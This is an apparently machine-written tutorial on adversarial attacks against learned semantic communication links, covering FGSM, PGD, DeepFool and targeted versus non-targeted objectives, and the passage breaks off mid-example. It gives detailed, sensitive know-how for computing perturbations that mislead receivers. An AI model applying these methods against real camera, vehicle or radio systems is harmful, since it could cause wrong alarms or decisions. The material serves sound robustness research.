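# Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Communication Systems

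## Learned communication systems and where an attacker can disturb them

Semantic communication is data transmission in which engineers judge a link by whether the receiver recovers the meaning of a message, not by bit errors alone. Most current designs use neural networks at both ends of the link. An adversarial attack adds a small calculated change, called a perturbation, to the data before transmission or to the radio signal on its way, so that the receiver recovers a wrong meaning. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the receiver recovers any wrong meaning, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the receiver recovers the specific wrong meaning the attacker chose in advance.

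Nobody has a definition of "meaning" that works for all data, so researchers usually use a proxy. They attach a classifier to the receiver and count the meaning as preserved if the classifier outputs the right label.

### The path of one image

*Is Semantic Communications Secure?* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its system with a security camera that sends pictures to a monitoring centre, which needs to know whether they show an intruder. The system is simulated on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey pixels each. Three neural networks process every picture. The encoder, on the camera's side, maps the 784 pixel values to a short list of radio symbols (40 in the attack simulations), and the radio channel adds noise to them. The decoder maps the noisy symbols back to 784 pixel values, and the task classifier maps the rebuilt picture to one of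 the ten digits.

A conventional link does the same job in separate stages. A compression program such as JPEG first removes redundancy from the picture (source coding). An error-correcting code such as LDPC then adds controlled redundancy to protect the bits (channel coding), and a modulator turns the bits into radio symbols. The receiver undoes these stages in reverse order. Claude Shannon proved that separating source and channel coding loses no performance in the limit of infinitely long blocks of data. Real blocks are finite, and engineers have to fix the rates of both codes for one expected channel quality. If the channel is worse than expected, the error-correcting code fails and the picture breaks down almost at once, which engineers call the cliff effect. Because the rates are fixed, a better channel does not make the picture any sharper.

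Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz (2018), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission*, removed the separate stages. In their method, DeepJSCC, one network maps n pixel values directly to k complex radio symbols, with no bits in between, and a second network maps the received symbols back to pixels. A normalisation step scales the symbols so that every picture goes out with the same total energy. The channel sits between the two networks as a layer without trainable weights:

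received signal = h · z + noise

Here z is the vector of sent symbols and h is the channel gain, which equals 1 on a channel that only adds noise. Training passes many pictures through the whole chain and adjusts both networks together to reduce the average pixel error. In simulations by Bourtsoulatze and colleagues, DeepJSCC outperformed JPEG and JPEG2000 paired with an ideal channel code when the signal was weak and bandwidth was scarce. Its picture quality also declined gradually as the channel got worse.

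The method requires a differentiable channel model, because training has to carry error information from the decoder back through the channel to the encoder. Differentiability also lets an attacker who holds the trained networks calculate how a change in any pixel or radio symbol affects the final output. The bit decisions in a conventional receiver are not differentiable, so Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, had to use the structure of the LDPC code to attack a conventional link.

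The original DeepJSCC trains only for pixel accuracy. Sagduyu and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, with weight 0.2, for the amount by which the classifier's error on rebuilt pictures exceeds its error on clean ones. They alternate this training with retraining the classifier on rebuilt pictures over several rounds, because a classifier that has seen only clean digits does poorly on noisy ones.

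### Scores, losses and norms

Two quantities describe how well such a link works without an attacker. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the received signal divided by the power of the noise, usually in decibels: at 0 dB the two are equal, and at 10 dB the signal is ten times stronger. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the pixels sent and the pixels rebuilt,

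MSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x is the original picture and x̂ the rebuilt one. With 40 symbols per picture, Sagduyu and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.026 at 0 dB and 0.016 at 10 dB. Many papers convert MSE to the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX²/MSE), where MAX is the largest possible pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 is a PSNR of 20 dB.

Neither quantity captures the meaning. For that, one needs the output of the task classifier, which is a list of scores s(1), s(2) and so on, one for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

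p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

The predicted class is the one with the largest p. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits a given class y, and equals −log p(y). For example, if three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is.

Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and calculates the gradient with respect to the input. Each entry in that gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value or one component of the radio signal increases. Most attacks use this gradient to compute a perturbation.

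The perturbation δ has to stay small under a chosen norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L∞ norm is the largest single change. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, whereas turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. An L∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the faint change to every pixel but not the single white dot, and an L2 limit of 1 does the opposite. Attack results mean little without the norm used and the bound ε placed on it.

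The L2 norm suits radio signals because its square is the perturbation's energy. Radio researchers often state the limit on the perturbation as a power ratio. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the perturbation's power divided by the noise power, and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the perturbation's power divided by the signal power. In decibels, PSR equals PNR minus SNR. At an SNR of 5 dB, a perturbation as strong as the noise has a PNR of 0 dB and a PSR of −5 dB, so its power is a little under a third of the signal's.

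### Two places to add a perturbation

In a source-domain attack, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, so the encoder receives x + δ. In a channel-domain attack, the attacker transmits δ over the air, so the decoder receives r + δ, where r is the signal it would have received without the attack.

A source-domain attacker needs access to the data before encoding, but no radio equipment. The attacker could alter a stored file or, as Sagduyu and colleagues suggest, place a small deceptive object in front of the camera. An object gives much coarser control than a file because the attacker cannot set each pixel separately. To calculate the gradient, the attacker needs the encoder, the decoder, the task classifier and a model of the channel between them. The attacker does not know the channel noise in advance, so the perturbation has to work despite it. Because a DeepJSCC encoder normalises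 its output, the altered picture is transmitted at the same power as a clean one, and measuring power at the receiver would not reveal the attack.

A channel-domain attacker needs a transmitter within range but no access to the camera, and computes the gradient only through the decoder and the classifier. To tailor a perturbation to one picture, the attacker must know that picture's signal before it has finished arriving. Zhang, Shao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the entire coding scheme and observes the received signal, noise included, before choosing δ. This is a worst case, as they say, because part of the noise arises inside the receiver's electronics. A real attacker's signal would also change in strength and phase along its own path to the receiver, and would have to line up in time with the symbols it is meant to disturb.

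Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, argue that a plain norm bound describes over-the-air attacks poorly because bandwidth, modulation and propagation rule out many perturbations that the bound allows. A simulation that lets the attacker pick any δ within the bound therefore tends to overstate what an attacker could do by radio with the same power. An attacker can get around the timing problem with an input-agnostic perturbation, which is computed without knowing the message and meant to work on many messages.

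Attackers also differ in how much they know about the networks, regardless of their point of entry. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can calculate gradients directly. Without that access, a black-box attacker has to send queries and study the outputs, or train an imitation of the system and attack that. Zhang, Liang and colleagues add a grey-box category for attackers who observe some internal signals, such as confidence scores or the metadata that two devices exchange to coordinate.

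All of these are test-time attacks, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to networks that are already trained. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the training data. In a backdoor attack, the corrupted data make the network fail whenever a chosen trigger appears, such as a sticker in an image or a phase shift in a signal.

### What "semantic" refers to

The phrase "semantic adversarial attack" has two meanings. In work on communication systems, an attack is semantic because it changes the received meaning, even though the perturbation obeys a norm bound and may look like faint noise. In computer vision, a "semantic adversarial example" is often a natural-looking change to the input, such as a different colour or pose, with no norm bound. Usage varies even within communications. Zhang, Liang and colleagues use "semantic manipulation" to describe an attacker paraphrasing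 or reordering a text, which is closer to the computer vision sense. Here "semantic" has only the communication sense.

Meaning in this sense depends on the classifier. Sagduyu and colleagues note that a rebuilt digit may look much like the original and still receive the wrong label. A person at the monitoring centre might read it correctly, but the attack has changed its meaning for the machine, which is what matters when the machine raises the alarm.

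### From adversarial images to semantic links

Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that changes too faint for people to notice could make an image classifier fail, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of these networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). When an input has thousands of values, a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output.

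Meanwhile, radio engineers were starting to use the same kind of network. O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, trained a transmitter and receiver together as a single network. Sadeghi and Larsson then applied adversarial attacks to radio systems, first in 2018 to classifiers that identify a signal's modulation, and in 2019 to learned radio links of the kind O'Shea and Hoydis had described. In both cases a calculated perturbation did more harm than ordinary jamming noise of equal power. Those links carried abstract messages, however, and damage was measured by the share of messages received wrongly. The systems that Sagduyu and colleagues attacked in 2022 also compress the source data and end in a task classifier, which gives the attacker a second point of entry and a different goal, to cause a wrong label.

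### How far semantic communication has come

Nearly everything known about these attacks comes from research models, because no finished mobile standard includes semantic communication yet. However, 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network specifications, approved its study of 6G use cases in March 2026, and Zhang, Shao and colleagues count two semantic communication use cases in it.

One of them appears in a June 2025 draft, 3GPP's *Study on 6G Use Cases and Service Requirements* (2025). A self-driving car cannot see past an obstacle and requests help from the network. The base station selects other cars nearby, whose AI-based encoders turn their sensor data into "semantic features" such as the size, position and velocity of objects. A decoder in the first car combines these features with the car's own view. The draft's only requirement for this case is that the network provide efficient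 ways for devices to collaborate. That requirement does not mention semantic coding, so the draft is weaker support for standardisation than *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025) suggests when it calls the acceptance of this use case an important foundation. The base station also verifies the data from the helping cars to prevent malicious attacks, but the draft gives no method. Such a check would probably miss a perturbation that reaches the first car's antenna directly.

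The 6G radio design is staying close to 5G. According to the speakers' slides from an April webinar, in ATIS's *3GPP Release 20* (2026), 3GPP plans to reuse 5G's LDPC and polar codes where appropriate, and 6G must be able to operate without AI. The nearest thing to a learned link is in the current upgrade of 5G, where 3GPP is working on paired models that compress channel measurements. Microwave Journal's *First 6G RAN Study Approved* reports that 3GPP finished its first study of 6G radio scenarios in June 2026 and agreed a timeline for the first specifications. The main radio study is due to run until June 2027, and the chairs had proposed completing the specifications in March 2029.

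*Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists proposals from a 3GPP workshop in March 2025, including plans by Qualcomm and ZTE to use joint source-channel coding for channel measurements. The paper is enthusiastic, and its lead authors' university helped start one of the standards projects it describes. That project is at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which announced it along with a second report in *LS/o on initiation of new Technical Reports* (2025). Progress at ITU is slow. An ITU project on semantic communication for connected devices began in 2021, and ITU's *Requirement and Architectural Analysis for Semantic Communication Services for IoT* (2026) was still a draft after a meeting in February 2026.

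Networks also lack the means to handle semantic traffic as a separate class. *Semantic Communication for Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), a survey of satellite and airborne links, points out that a network cannot currently request or guarantee a semantic level of service. Measurement is also unsettled. At a panel in early summer 2026, summarised by Next G Alliance's *Technology Roadmap Working Group*, Aylin Yener, who co-wrote *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, said that after 15 years she still had no semantic metric she was happy with. The panel settled on task success rate as a workable basis for comparison. It also warned that a system that conveys meaning could let an adversary induce wrong decisions, and that applications that control machines will need limits on their actions.

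## Choosing a perturbation under a norm bound

An attacker who holds the trained networks still has to pick one perturbation δ from the infinitely many that are small enough. Researchers pose this choice as one of two optimisation problems. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker raises the loss as far as the norm bound allows:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the input under attack, y is its true class and L is the cross-entropy loss at the end of the chain. In the smallest-perturbation problem, the attacker looks for the least change that causes an error:

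minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x)

Both formulas describe a non-targeted attack. An attacker with a chosen wrong class lowers the loss for that class instead.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adopted the fixed-budget problem because it guarantees that no attack within the bound can succeed if the loss stays low even at the worst δ. The problem also fits a radio attacker whose transmitter has a known maximum power. The smallest-perturbation problem is more useful for comparing systems when nobody knows the right budget in advance. Zhang, Shao and colleagues use a version of it to compare DeepJSCC with a conventional link. They look for the least attack power that raises the MSE to about 0.03 (a PSNR of 15 dB), rather than the least power that causes a misclassification.

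A method for solving either problem can be used to solve the other. An attacker can run a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε to narrow down the smallest one that works. Conversely, the size of the smallest successful perturbation for every test picture gives the accuracy at every ε. Papers do not always keep the two problems separate. Sagduyu and colleagues state their problem as minimising the perturbation's power, but then take a gradient step of a given strength, which addresses the fixed-budget problem.

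In the fixed-budget problem, the loss is only a proxy for the error the attacker wants. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 means the true class has a probability below 0.1, so some other class ranks higher. A loss below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means the true class has more than half the probability, so the classifier is right. Between these values, the classifier may be right or wrong.

### One step along the gradient

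Deep networks are too complicated for an exact solution to either problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, simplified matters by treating the loss as linear near x:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + gᵀδ

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and gᵀδ is the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. The attacker now only has to make that sum as large as possible.

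Under an L2 bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives gᵀδ ≤ ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂, with equality only if δ points in the same direction as g. The best step is therefore

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

and it raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₂. Under an L∞ bound, the attacker can set each entry of δ separately to anything between −ε and ε. Each product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, so the best step is

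δ = ε · sign(g)

The step ε sign(g) raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the same amount, however little that pixel affects the loss, whereas the L2 step changes pixels most where the gradient is large.

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 step "Fast Gradient L2", while radio papers usually call it the fast gradient method (FGM). Some descriptions of FGSM leave out the sign. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) gives the FGSM formula as ε times the plain gradient, and Sagduyu and colleagues describe their FGSM perturbation as the gradient weighted by a "perturbation strength". The difference matters when reproducing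 a result, because a strength of 0.3 changes every pixel by 0.3 with the sign, but without it the size of the change depends on the gradient.

A small linear classifier shows how the norm affects the answer. Suppose the input has three values, the weights are w = (2, −1, 2), and the classifier picks one class if the score wᵀx + b is positive and the other if it is negative. The current score is 0.6, so the attacker has to lower it by 0.6. The L2 norm of w is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so an L2 perturbation of size ε lowers the score by at most 3ε. The smallest one that reaches the boundary has norm 0.6/3 = 0.2:

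δ = −(0.6/9) · (2, −1, 2) ≈ (−0.133, 0.067, −0.133)

The sum of the absolute weights is 5, so the smallest L∞ perturbation has norm 0.6/5 = 0.12:

δ = (−0.12, 0.12, −0.12)

The dot product of either vector with the weights is −0.6. Each vector is the smallest possible under its own norm but slightly larger than necessary under the other. The L2 solution has an L∞ norm of 0.133, and the L∞ solution has an L2 norm of 0.208. A fixed budget of 0.15 would fail under L2, leaving a score of 0.15, but succeed under L∞, lowering the score to −0.15.

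For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation under its max-norm bound. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that near-linearity also explains the vulnerability of deep networks. It used networks that are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space. Clean inputs and their FGSM versions fell in different regions, and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction did. This counts against the explanation in its original form, although FGSM still works on many networks. The linear approximation is also less reliable in the attack direction than in a random one,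 which is a good reason to take several short steps instead of one long one.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the fixed-budget problem approximately by recomputing the gradient after every step. The name comes from minimisation; the attacker minimises the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. One run goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting perturbation δ within the norm bound.
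2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α to δ: α · sign(g) under an L∞ bound, or α · g/‖g‖₂ under an L2 bound.
4. If δ now exceeds the bound, project it back to the nearest point that satisfies the bound.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

Projection is simple for both norms. Under an L∞ bound of 0.1, the attacker reduces an entry of 0.13 to 0.1 and leaves entries within the limit unchanged. Under an L2 bound, the attacker scales down the whole vector if its norm exceeds the bound. For example, δ = (0.9, 1.2) has norm 1.5, so under a bound of 1 it becomes (0.6, 0.8). An attack on an image must also keep every pixel value within the valid range, usually 0 to 1.

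The random start matters because the loss of a deep network has many peaks within the bound, and a climb from one starting point reaches only one of them. The attacker can run PGD from several starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this helps by restarting PGD 100,000 times around individual pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The loss levelled off after a few steps in each run. The peaks were about as far apart as random points within the bound, but the loss at each was nearly the same.

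From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. Their evidence is good for the image classifiers they tested under an L∞ bound. As they acknowledge, it does not rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient methods have trouble finding. A semantic link also has a decoder and a noisy channel in front of its classifier, so the restarts are worth repeating there before relying on a single run.

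### Searching for the smallest perturbation

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, applies the arithmetic of the linear example again and again. With two classes and a score f(x) whose sign decides between them, it computes f and its gradient at the current point. It then pretends that f is linear and takes the smallest L2 step to the boundary of that linear classifier:

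step = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

Because the real boundary is curved, this step usually lands near it but not on it. The algorithm linearises again at the new point and repeats the step until the class changes. It then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, since the steps can converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary with the current class. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients, then steps toward the nearest boundary. An L∞ version divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference instead, and steps along its sign. The procedure is non-targeted because the nearest boundary determines the wrong class.

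Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the average size of the perturbations relative to the pictures, both in the L2 norm. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the ratio was 0.20 for DeepFool and 1.0 for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, it was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per MNIST digit, while FGSM took 20. The comparison somewhat exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM is designed for the L∞ norm and had to use the same ε for every picture, set so that 90% of them were misclassified. But on some datasets, no ε made FGSM succeed on every picture, which is a weakness of taking a single straight step.

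A simpler option is to fix the direction and search only for the length. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, did this for a network that recognises 11 types of radio modulation. For each class, they computed the normalised L2 step toward that class. They then repeatedly halved an interval of lengths to find a length that changed the network's output, and kept the shortest successful perturbation over all classes. This search can miss a shorter perturbation if the output changes more than once along the direction.

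Zhang, Shao and colleagues also test a method named after Carlini and Wagner, which turns the constraint into a penalty. In its adapted form, the attacker minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(D* − D, −κ)

where D is the distortion the perturbation causes, D* is the target, c sets the weight of the penalty and κ is a safety margin. The penalty falls as the distortion rises toward the target and stops falling once it exceeds the target by κ. (The paper prints D − D*, which would reward the attacker for low distortion. This is presumably a misprint.)

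When any of these searches finds a perturbation that works, a smaller one may still exist, and only a mathematical proof can rule that out. The size found is therefore an upper bound on the smallest size that works, and an estimate of robustness based on it may be too high. Zhang, Shao and colleagues write that PGD attacks give a tight *lower* bound on the required size, which is wrong because these attacks give an upper bound.

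### Why random noise does so little

Gaussian jamming is the obvious alternative to a calculated perturbation. The attacker needs no knowledge of the networks and simply transmits noise. To see why this wastes power, consider a linear score wᵀx with n inputs and a perturbation of L2 norm ε. If the perturbation lines up with w, the score changes by ε‖w‖₂. If it points in a random direction, the average change is zero, because it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The mean squared change is ε²‖w‖₂²/n, since on average only one part in n of the noise energy falls along w. A typical change is therefore

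ε‖w‖₂ / √n

and the aligned perturbation moves the score √n times as far.

The image link that Zhang, Shao and colleagues simulated sends 768 real values per picture. Typical noise needs √768 ≈ 27.7 times the norm of an aligned perturbation to move a linear score as far, which is 768 times the power, or about 29 dB more. The advantage is smaller for shorter transmissions. It is 16 dB for the system of Sagduyu and colleagues, which sends 40 symbols per digit, if each symbol is treated as one real value.

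The same calculation shows why a receiver that copes well with channel noise can still be vulnerable. With 768 values, an aligned perturbation at a PNR of −29 dB moves a linear score as much as the channel noise typically does. If the score starts five times that distance from the decision boundary, noise alone almost never causes an error. The attacker then needs five times the amplitude, which raises the PNR by 14 dB to −15 dB. The perturbation would still have only about 3% of the noise power.

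Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n rule also holds for nonlinear classifiers, up to constant factors and with high probability over the random direction, if the decision boundary does not curve too sharply. Their estimates matched measurements on several deep image classifiers. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights, under both Gaussian noise and noise spread uniformly within a norm bound.

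Fawzi and colleagues also analysed a case between pure noise and a fully optimised attack, in which the attacker can optimise the perturbation only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(n/m) times as large as it would be without the restriction. An attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions therefore needs about ten times the norm, or 20 dB more power. With thousands of dimensions, this is still far less power than noise would need. A radio attacker whose signal overlaps only part of a transmission is in a similar position, although the symbols within reach are not a random subspace.

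*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) also explains that random jamming is weak against semantic links because its energy does not line up with the directions to which the receiver is sensitive. A crafted perturbation's exact advantage over random jamming depends on the system's networks and has to be found by simulation.

### From norms to pixels and radio power

A bound such as ε = 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing the number of values and their range. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit changes by 0.3, the L2 norm is 0.3 · √784 = 8.4 and the mean squared change is 0.09. This is nearly five times the reconstruction MSE of the link of Sagduyu and colleagues, which is 0.019 at an SNR of 5 dB without an attack. Clipping makes the actual change somewhat smaller, because a black pixel cannot become darker. Goodfellow and colleagues defend large changes on MNIST because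 its pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

Fallahreyhani and colleagues use a much tighter bound of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale, on colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 values). If every value changes by the full amount, the L2 norm is 1.74, the mean squared change is about 0.001, and the PSNR is 30 dB, compared with 10.5 dB when every value changes by 0.3. The larger bound therefore allows about 90 times as much energy per value.

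In a radio attack, the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values gives the perturbation's average power. If the signal has power 1 per value and the SNR is 10 dB, the noise has power 0.1 per value. At a PNR of 0 dB, the perturbation can also have power up to 0.1 per value, which is a PSR of −10 dB. For 768 values, the squared norm is then at most 76.8 and the norm at most 8.8.

Sadeghi and Larsson, who introduced PNR and PSR for these attacks, suggested calling a perturbation nearly imperceptible if its PNR is at most 0 dB. This is a convention about power and does not guarantee that a detector would miss it. The conversion also needs care when the data already contain noise, as recordings of radio signals do. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) first separates the noise power from the total power P of the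 recording, using N = P/(SNR + 1) with the SNR as a plain ratio. For L values, this gives

ε = √(PNR · L · P / (SNR + 1))

At an SNR of 0 dB, treating all of P as signal would overstate the noise, and therefore the attacker's allowance, by 3 dB.

Over the air, the perturbation reaches the receiver by its own path, with its own gain hₐ:

received signal = h · z + hₐ · δ + noise

A bound on δ limits what the attacker transmits, while the receiver's networks respond to hₐ · δ. Fallahreyhani and colleagues therefore define two power ratios, one for the transmitted signals and one for the received signals. If the attacker transmits 10 dB below the sender and loses 20 dB more along the way, the perturbation arrives 30 dB below the signal. (They abbreviate the ratio as ASR, which in other papers stands for attack success rate.)

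A phase shift can weaken the attack even more than a loss of power can. Each symbol is a complex number, and hₐ rotates it by an angle θ. If every symbol rotates by the same angle, the effect of an aligned perturbation on the linearised loss is multiplied by cos θ. At 90 degrees the effect is zero, and at 180 degrees the perturbation lowers the loss and helps the receiver.

Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, showed in simulation that attacks on modulation classifiers fail at limited power if the attacker ignores the path its signal takes to the receiver. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), such an attack had almost no effect at a low perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR). Kim and colleagues also found that a perturbation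 that accounts for the path works only on the receiver it was designed for, because the path to another receiver is different.

An attacker who knows the channel gain hₐ can correct for it by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the complex conjugate of its gain, then scaling the result to norm ε. This undoes the phase rotation and puts more power on the symbols with stronger paths. For the linearised loss, Kim and colleagues instead invert the gains, choosing δ so that hₐ · δ arrives in proportion to the gradient. If the gain differs between symbols, inversion puts most of the power on those with the weakest paths, so it changes the loss less for the same transmit power. With two symbols of equal gradient and gains of 1 and 0.1, the conjugate rule changes the linearised loss about five times as much as inversion does, an advantage of 14 dB in power.

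### Carrying the gradient back through the link

Each of these methods needs the gradient of the loss at the point where the perturbation enters. For a source-domain attack on a semantic link, the loss depends on the picture through every stage:

picture → encoder → channel → decoder → task classifier → loss

The chain rule gives the gradient by working backward along this path, starting with the classifier's scores. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the true one. If the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first class is true, the derivatives are (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). The loss therefore rises if the first score falls or either of the others rises.

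Each stage then converts the derivative with respect to its output into one with respect to its input. It does this through its Jacobian J, the table of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a channel with a real gain h, the full gradient is

g = J_Eᵀ · h · J_Dᵀ · J_Cᵀ · (p − e)

where p holds the probabilities, e has a 1 at the true class and zeros elsewhere, and C, D and E stand for classifier, decoder and encoder. In the MNIST system of Sagduyu and colleagues, 10 derivatives for the scores become 784 for the rebuilt pixels, then 40 for the radio symbols and finally 784 for the original pixels. Ordinary training software does this in one backward pass. For a channel-domain attack, the calculation stops at the 40 symbols, so the encoder's Jacobian does not enter.

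The encoder normalises the signal's power, so a change to the picture that would only make the signal stronger or weaker has no effect after normalisation and contributes nothing to the source-domain gradient. A source-domain attacker can therefore change the direction of the transmitted vector but not its length.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues attack the distortion itself, so they leave the classifier out. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the received signal is

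2 · J_Dᵀ · (x̂ − x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt picture. (One of their formulas has the sign reversed, but a later one in the paper has it right.) Their attack takes normalised steps along this gradient and stops once the distortion reaches the target. The first step depends on whatever error the channel noise has already caused, because the gradient is zero where the rebuilt picture is perfect. Later steps amplify the parts of that error to which the decoder is most sensitive, so the perturbation gradually turns toward the link's weakest directions.

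Channel noise raises a further difficulty. The all-seeing attacker of Zhang, Shao and colleagues can compute the gradient at the exact noisy signal, but a source-domain attacker cannot. The sensible goal is then to raise the average loss over possible noise, and under ordinary smoothness conditions the gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can estimate it by simulating the channel m times:

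ḡ = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(x + δ, y; noise draw j)

The random error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so four times as many draws halve it. In PGD, the attacker makes fresh draws at every step. If the channel gain h is also random, the simulation has to draw a new gain each time.

With a single noise draw, the attacker would fit the perturbation partly to noise that will not occur again. Setting the noise to zero avoids this randomness and works well at high SNR. At low SNR, however, the noise-free gradient can differ considerably from the average gradient, because the networks are not linear over the range of the noise. Sagduyu and colleagues do not report how many noise draws they used to compute their gradients. An attack based on too few draws would make the link look more robust than it is.

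For FGSM, the attacker has to average the gradient over noise draws before taking its sign. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is 0.3 in one noise draw and −0.1 in two others. The average is positive, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter, although a majority vote over the three signs would make it darker. The attacker also has to test the finished perturbation on new noise draws, since success on the draws used to compute it may be partly luck. The test should count wrong labels, because a few draws with very large losses can produce a high average loss.

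## Targeted and non-targeted objectives

An attacker who wants any wrong label raises the loss on the true label y. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label t lowers the loss on t. Under an L∞ bound of ε, the two attacks compare as follows, with all gradients taken with respect to the input:

| | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Success | the output is any class except y | the output is t |
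| Objective | maximise L(x + δ, y) | minimise L(x + δ, t) |
| FGSM | δ = +ε · sign(∇L(x, y)) | δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x, t)) |
| One PGD step | δ ← Π[δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y))] | δ ← Π[δ − α · sign(∇L(x + δ, t))] |

Here α is the step size and Π projects δ back to the norm bound. Under an L2 bound, g/‖g‖₂ replaces sign(g).

The sign of the gradient step differs between the two attacks because the gradient points toward higher loss. A non-targeted attacker steps up the gradient to raise the loss on the correct label y, which moves the classifier away from the right answer. A targeted attacker steps down the gradient to lower the loss on the target label t, which moves the classifier toward t. Switching from a non-targeted to a targeted attack therefore requires changing both the label and the sign. Changing only the label pushes the input away from t, and changing only the sign makes the receiver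 more certain of the right answer.

Sadeghi and Larsson wrote the L2 form of the targeted and non-targeted steps for radio signals, and Sagduyu and colleagues use the same two objectives for semantic links. Apart from the sign, the chain-rule calculation changes only in the vector e, whose single 1 moves from the true class to the target class t. A targeted step therefore takes no more computation than a non-targeted one.

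The two gradients mix the classes differently. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in terms of the scores s and probabilities p. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it can be rearranged into

∇L(x, y) = Σ p(i) · [∇s(i) − ∇s(y)], summed over all i except y

−∇L(x, t) = Σ p(i) · [∇s(t) − ∇s(i)], summed over all i except t

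Each bracketed term is the direction that most rapidly increases one class's score relative to another's. The non-targeted step moves toward all the wrong classes at once, with more weight on the more probable ones. The targeted step raises the score of class t relative to every other class, with most of the weight on the classes that currently rank highest.

### An example with three classes

Suppose the input has two values and the attacker adds δ = (u, v). The scores are linear:

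- A: 2.0 + u
- B: 1.6 + v
- C: 0.5 − u − v

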